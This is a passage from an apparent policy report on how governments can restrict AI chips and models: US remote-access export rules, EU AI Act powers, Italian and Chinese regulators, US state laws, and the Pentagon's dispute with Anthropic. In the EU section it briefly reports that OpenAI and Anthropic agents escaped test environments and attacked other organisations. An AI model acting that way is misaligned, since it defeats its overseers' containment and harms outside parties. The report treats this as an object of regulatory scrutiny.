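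BIS tried to close this route with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

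TPP stands for total processing performance. To calculate it for one chip, BIS takes the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, doubles it because each involves a multiplication and an addition, and multiplies the result by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

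- 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s total 11,984,824, just below the limit, and 758 exceed it. National Law Review estimates that it takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s to reach the limit. The INF Tech arrangement would have been nearly seven times the limit.

That threshold is low by the standards of frontier training, but it still allows serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 757 chips, the same run would take about five months instead of two. That run is small by 2026 standards, so the rule probably obstructs the largest Chinese projects much more than smaller ones.

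BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that are linked, including digitally, to work as one. A company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. It could use them to answer customers' questions, but not for a single large training run.

#### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 200 servers to a data centre in Norway. It has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

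Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a customer outside the restricted countries also counts if it trains models for a company inside one or provides models to such a company. If the Norwegian data centre takes on such a customer two years later, and its supply passes the threshold, it needs a licence from BIS even though the servers haven't moved. A data centre that was already supplying this much computing power when the rule took effect has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

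Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up somewhere else. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

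Checks inside these countries depend partly on their governments. Singapore said it was studying the rule (Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026)). Malaysia's trade minister had announced shortly beforehand that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Washington has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with possible consequences that include import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls, according to the text of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)).

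The new control has some large gaps. National Law Review points out that it does not apply to chips in the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting them in Virginia. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, though Katten found the rule's explanation inconsistent on whether operators of these systems will need a licence after 90 days.

The government had also loosened a related control ten months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips bound for China. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) required the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote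 users. Licensing direct sales to China while tightening control over Chinese customers in Norway is a little odd, although the sales policy covers less powerful chips.

### Does BIS have the power?

BIS has a better legal argument for this rule than Commerce had for its June order. A chip that crosses a border is plainly an export, and American controls still apply to it afterwards. A "transfer (in-country)" can also require a licence, and the term includes a change in how someone uses an item inside a foreign country. If a data centre starts renting its chips to a Chinese company, BIS can argue that their use has changed.

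BIS's earlier cloud opinions and its support for the Remote Access Security Act both weaken the legal case for the rule. The 90-day deadline may be the weakest part. A data centre that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips hasn't exported anything or changed how the chips are used, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule has covered some rentals from the start. That rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this to include chips sent to a third country if a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and National Law Review ridicules the idea that the prohibition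 had existed all along. Companies could reasonably have thought otherwise, since BIS did not state this reading in the 2023 rule and then said in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The way the government made the rule may give challengers more to use against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). WilmerHale takes BIS's statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

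The New York Times has alleged that Commerce Secretary Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China. It also alleged that the future operator of the A201 data centre is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. If this is true, part of the obstacle to enforcement was inside the US government.

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to put the rule into force without first asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

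A foreign data-centre operator that thinks the rule is unlawful still has a strong reason to comply. Data centres that miss the 90-day deadline "face future export restrictions", and one that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can. American officials can therefore enforce the rule without sending anyone to Johor. The threat of restrictions will weaken if Chinese chips become good enough to replace Nvidia's.

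### Hosted models

The R Street Institute argues that software has no physical chokepoint, an argument that applies most directly to hosted models. It adds that banks check their customers because of an anti-money-laundering law that does not apply to AI companies. It concludes that Anthropic had no mechanism for complying with the June order as written.

This holds for orders that try to exclude only some users. Anthropic already barred customers in China, but in February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in publicising such figures because it favours strict controls on China, but the figures also reflect badly on its own checks.

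An order to switch off the whole model avoids this problem, because the developer can cut off all access. Once a breach is discovered, a hosted model is easier to control than a chip, because the developer can end access by closing the fraudulent account, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working.

A government can also create the missing mechanism for checking customers. Five months after R Street published its criticism, BIS imposed customer checks on the chip trade, where banking law doesn't apply either. Developers could ask for identity documents before giving anyone access to the most dangerous capabilities. Some people would get through with borrowed identities, as they do at banks, so developers can also limit what new accounts may do and watch for unusual patterns.

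The chokepoint has two main limits. First, the US government can't switch off a model that a Chinese company hosts in China. It can only make the model harder for people in America to use or pay for. Second, a developer can switch off only its own copy, so if a thief takes the weights, the government has the same problem as if the developer had published them.

### Open weights

Until a developer publishes an open-weight model, it is no harder to stop than a hosted one, because only that developer has the files. Once other people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them.

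In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not retrieve those that people had already saved.

Even then, the size of the largest models gives the state a little leverage. A model with a trillion weights takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and running it well usually takes a server with several data-centre chips. Most users will therefore go to a hosting company, and a government can give that company orders. Such orders would inconvenience a business more than a determined criminal group, which could rent a server under a false name or use a smaller model on its own hardware.

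A government that restricts a hosted model therefore has to consider how soon somebody will publish an equivalent open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Both estimates predate the Mythos models and concern general ability. An average can also understate the gap if developers train open-weight models to do well on familiar tests.

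The gap in a particular dangerous skill may be much longer or shorter. According to Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Its Chinese developer publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so if the tests were right, there was no gap for those vulnerabilities. There probably was a gap for the hardest cyberattacks, where Mythos 5 was apparently well ahead.

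A ban can delay attackers at most until it ends or until an open-weight model has the same skill, whichever comes first. If an open-weight model will have that skill in four months, a one-month ban delays attackers by at most one month, and a one-year ban by at most four.

A delay of a few months can be useful if, for example, a software company that learns of a flaw uses the time to repair it before attackers have a tool that finds it. This is easier if the ban exempts defenders, which the June order did not do.

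The government may be able to lengthen the gap by restricting chips, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Still, the gap was only months long in 2025, three years after the controls began. It might have been shorter without them, but there is no way to check. Smuggled and rented chips presumably helped keep it short, as did training on the answers of American hosted models.

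### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to stop software at its borders before. Until late 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it generally required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

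The export controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later exported the program lawfully by printing its source code, shipping the books to Europe and scanning the pages into computers there.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over the controls in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. His case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, led to the 1999 free-speech ruling that the appeals court then withdrew. By that year, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without denying foreigners the technology. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to sell retail encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a one-time review, and it lifted most restrictions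 on published source code.

The controls did have an effect, although people often cite this history as proof that software controls fail. American companies sold weakened versions of their web browsers abroad for much of the decade, and most users used whatever encryption came with their browser. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message protected by one of these versions in about eight days. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, security researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on the weak encryption keys.

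Open-weight models closely resemble encryption software. People can copy both at almost no cost, foreign developers offer substitutes, and controls mostly restrain companies that obey the law. A government order to delete a published model would probably be no more successful than the investigation of Zimmermann.

PGP is a much weaker comparison for hosted models, because it ran on its users' own computers and Zimmermann couldn't turn it off. It also took only one programmer working at home, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. A government that can't recall a model may therefore still be able to slow down the next one.

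A good encryption program can protect messages for decades, so once a government had failed to stop PGP from spreading, it had more or less failed for good. But a published AI model falls behind newer ones within months, and defenders with better models can find and fix many of the software flaws it could be used to exploit. That helps less with dangers that a software update can't fix, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, which stay dangerous however old the model is.

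## Statutory powers to restrict or withdraw a model

The US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026 under an export law that has no procedure for judging AI, and the company got no hearing. Other governments have laws that specify in advance who can restrict a model, on what grounds and after which steps. Some of these laws let officials keep a model off the market even if its developer objects. Others only require disclosure. The developer must publish its safety plans or report accidents, and may pay a penalty if it lies or stays silent, but it can still release a dangerous model if it describes the model truthfully.

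### The European Union's AI Act

Developers can release a general-purpose model in the European Union without prior approval. The AI Act requires them to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later.

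The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks are not enough, it has formal powers under the AI Act to request information (*Article 91*), conduct evaluations (*Article 92*), take measures against a model (*Article 93*) and impose fines (*Article 101*).

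Suppose Northlight, the invented company whose model helps amateurs attack waterworks, hosts that model in California and sells access in Europe. The AI Office can ask for Northlight's safety tests, but it must state why it wants them, when they are due and the fine for a false answer. If the reply is inadequate, or if the EU's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself.

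The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when evaluating a model, to ask for the weights, the source code and the same access that Northlight's own employees have. The Commission can also make Northlight turn off its logs so that the company cannot watch the tests. If outside experts carry out the evaluation, the Commission has to consider whether they had contracts with any model provider in the previous 12 months.

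If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can ask Northlight to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. Northlight can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, but not before it asks for a withdrawal, even though a withdrawal is much harsher. A withdrawal still has to be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably want comparable evidence.

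Although the article calls it a "request", a company that refuses can be fined under the act up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, while a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and the documents they mention, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

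All this could take months, and a dangerous model might stay on sale throughout. The implementing regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026 therefore allows interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence seems at first sight to show one, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market. This is the closest European equivalent to the June letter. The provision sets no end date and does not mention a hearing beforehand, although Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review any Commission decision under the act.

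A company might also challenge the interim power itself. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but neither of the authorising articles mentions an interim ban. The company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it seek a withdrawal, so an interim order only speeds up something the act allows.

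An EU withdrawal would be easier to carry out than the June order, because it would depend on customers' location rather than their nationality. Northlight could block European connections and keep selling everywhere else. But a recall would achieve little if Northlight had published the weights.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries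 of their training data nor taken part in the voluntary, informal talks.

The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments over the summer and attacked other organisations. In September a spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what companies told it.

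In October the AI Office asked both companies about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first real test of the rules. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, each company received two requests, and the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not restricted a model or fined a developer.

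The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some specialists therefore think it does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

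The companies have the more natural reading of the exemption, since an experiment that goes wrong is still an experiment. But the Commission has two good replies. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's live systems is operating in those conditions, whatever its developer intended. Second, the act requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and this duty would mean little if it began only when the model went on sale.

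The Commission has been much slower than the Commerce Department, which went from a phone call to a binding order in one afternoon. The cases are not fully comparable, because the Commission was asking about attacks that were already over, while Commerce was acting against a product on sale. Europe's emergency procedure is still untested, and political pressure could discourage the Commission from using it, since President Trump has accused the EU of aiming its technology laws at American companies. Those companies cannot avoid the Commission's powers by staying out of voluntary schemes. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's code of practice but still has to comply with the act.

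### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy used an ordinary privacy law to make a chatbot unavailable three years before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect. Its data-protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations in the EU may use personal data.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for using so much of it in training. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

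OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked Italian users within about a day of the order. In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check that relied largely on self-reported ages. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block.

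The block was easy for OpenAI to impose, but determined users could avoid it fairly easily. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while searches for and use of tools that disguise a user's location rose. This kind of evasion is tolerable when an order only has to change a company's behaviour, but not when the order is meant to keep a dangerous tool from a few capable criminals, because they are the users most likely to get around a block.

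The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though people could apparently still reach the website. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

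Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not negotiate a prompt return. A company that wants European customers has a reason to comply even without an office in Europe, but DeepSeek had said it was not in the market. The order also could not affect Italians who ran DeepSeek's published weights on their own computers, because those users sent the company no data.

In November 2024, after a 19-month investigation, the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million over the events of 2023 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

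The court based its decision on which country's regulator had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company deals mainly with the authority of the EU country where it has its main office. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and according to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court thought Italy had lost its jurisdiction from then on. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* notes that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

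The annulment removed the penalty imposed after a long investigation, but it did not undo the changes OpenAI had made to get ChatGPT back online. Those changes had improved the product within a month of a hasty provisional order. This could encourage regulators to prefer emergency orders, even when they have time for a proper hearing. The AI Act avoids the jurisdiction problem because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models throughout the EU.

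### Filing before release in China

China has gone further than Europe by requiring companies to clear many AI services with officials before the public can use them. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The filing works much like a licence, because a company is not supposed to launch a service until officials accept it.

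According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and, separately, its generative service with the provincial office. A product that only calls a model someone else has already filed can usually go through a simpler local registration. A live service must display its model's name and its filing or registration number.

A technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024 indicates what the security assessment involves. It lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of acceptable questions, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

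The CAC had accepted 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that another 446 passed in 2025, bringing the total to 748. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 by the end of February 2026. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists 72 more, which brings the total to 868 by the end of April.

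Officials in Beijing say the average filing there now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They said this while promoting the city's services, and the figure may exclude the time companies spend preparing. Mark Zuckerberg has said no rule should delay American models by a month, which is half as long.

These figures are strong evidence that a government can run a system of approval before release. Chinese developers have also produced some of the best open-weight models in the world under this system, so it has not ruined the industry. But the Chinese government mostly tests what a service will say, and a model could give acceptable answers about politics while being very good at breaking into computers. China's experience therefore doesn't show that approval catches the dangers that worried American officials in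 June.

The system has other limits as a precedent. It does not apply to models that a company uses only for research or internal work, so it would not have covered the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The published totals leave out applicants that failed or gave up. Compliance is also far from complete. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, but does not specify how many had skipped the filing.

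Critics object most to the censorship, since users lose access to lawful and accurate information about their own country. They also say the process is vague. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's first application had failed for no clear reason. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. A large company can absorb such a delay more easily than a start-up can. A developer that has to guess what officials want will also probably make its model refuse more requests than the rules require.

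### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives no official the power to stop the release of a frontier model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously injured. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the model can stay on sale.

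In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the attorney general seek a court order against a developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The report he then commissioned to guide state policy did not recommend such a power, but a report California published in November 2026 proposes emergency shutdown orders.

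As introduced, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. A certifier could have revoked a model's certification, but the developer would have lost only that protection and could still have sold the model.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new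 state office will oversee developers, but it cannot block the release of their models.

Merits & Tree also list Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. It appears to follow California's approach of published safety plans and penalties, without a veto over releases.

California and New York lack a power to prohibit models because their governors rejected the versions legislators had drafted. Newsom and Hochul had serious reasons, including the worry that a vague ban would drive developers away or make them liable for harms they could not predict. Their objections concerned whether a state should intervene in this way, rather than whether it could.

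### Consumer law and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can investigate AI companies without an AI statute. It can act against deceptive practices, such as a false claim about safety. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

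The FTC has used this general power before to take AI systems out of use. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models built from customers' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled, and neither was a frontier developer. If a company contested the case, the FTC would usually need a court order to stop a product quickly, and it would have to show an unfair or deceptive practice, not merely a dangerous capability. That makes consumer law a slow way to deal with an urgent security risk, but it gives the company a much better chance to respond than it had in June.

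### Federal attempts to override the states

A determined federal effort to replace state disclosure laws might succeed. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk and directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. A draft FTC policy statement on manipulating AI outputs, which Merits & Tree date to July 2026, appears to result from that directive.

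Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order. SB 53 would be hard to challenge under the FTC's theory because it does not require any model to change its answers. Congress had not settled the matter by September, when OpenAI was still asking it for mandatory national rules, and Trahan was still revising her federal bill in November. For now, developers have to follow each state law as it takes effect.

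The table sets out the main powers and how far officials had used them by early December 2026.

| Power | Trigger | Decision-maker | Company's right to be heard | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request for information or evaluation | Doubts about compliance; for evaluations, also possible systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | Written reasons and a deadline; informal talks may come first | Requests to more than 30 companies, then to OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents; no known compulsory evaluation |
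| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal | Where "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Possible talks beforehand; at least 21 days to answer before a fine; court review | None |
| EU interim ban | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | European Commission | No hearing specified beforehand; court review | None |
| Italian order to stop processing data | Suspected breach of the GDPR | The Garante | Mostly after the order; court review | ChatGPT in 2023, for four weeks; DeepSeek in 2025 |
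| Chinese filing before release | Public generative AI service that could influence opinion | Provincial and central internet regulators | Little sign of one; one applicant reported no clear reason for its failure | 868 services accepted by the end of April 2026 |
| Penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Failure to publish, report or follow a safety framework | A court, at the state attorney general's request | Full court proceedings | No power to stop a release; RAISE not yet in force |
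| FTC action under consumer law | Unfair or deceptive practice | The FTC, or a judge if it wants a quick halt | Agency or court proceedings, unless the company settles | Investigation of frontier developers confirmed in September 2026 |

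## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the limits courts set

A government can have the legal power to act against an AI company and still use that power unlawfully, for instance to punish the company for criticising officials. Two American courts considered that possibility in 2026, after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain over a contract dispute. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August, and an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in the government's favour in September.

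### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin writes that the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and that the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

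National security users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's contract terms let the Pentagon use it for foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

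In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the legislators who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

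The Pentagon believed that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military carries out, and two incidents strengthened this view. In one, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a software company for permission during an operation.

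In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to another contractor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

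On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

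### Two designations and a boycott

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this rule would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it.

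Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. The table draws on Lin's order, National Law Review and Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against tampering with military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
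| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the designation barred | Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
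| Where a company can challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Neither designation stopped Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. In court, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation as far narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for the Pentagon's national security systems.

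The announcement had already alarmed customers, and more than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic how it would affect them. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received the written section 4713 determination only on 19 March, so it had to start its case before seeing the full reasons for its exclusion.

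### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, the boycott and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against all three on 27 August. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the announcements.

The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's executives testified that this was impossible because the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests and approves each replacement. The executives had an interest in saying this, but the government had every reason to rebut their testimony and offered no evidence against it.

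The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could do the same, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version. She also held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, so it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none.

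Lin's constitutional findings matter more for other disputes. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway, not merely that it could have.

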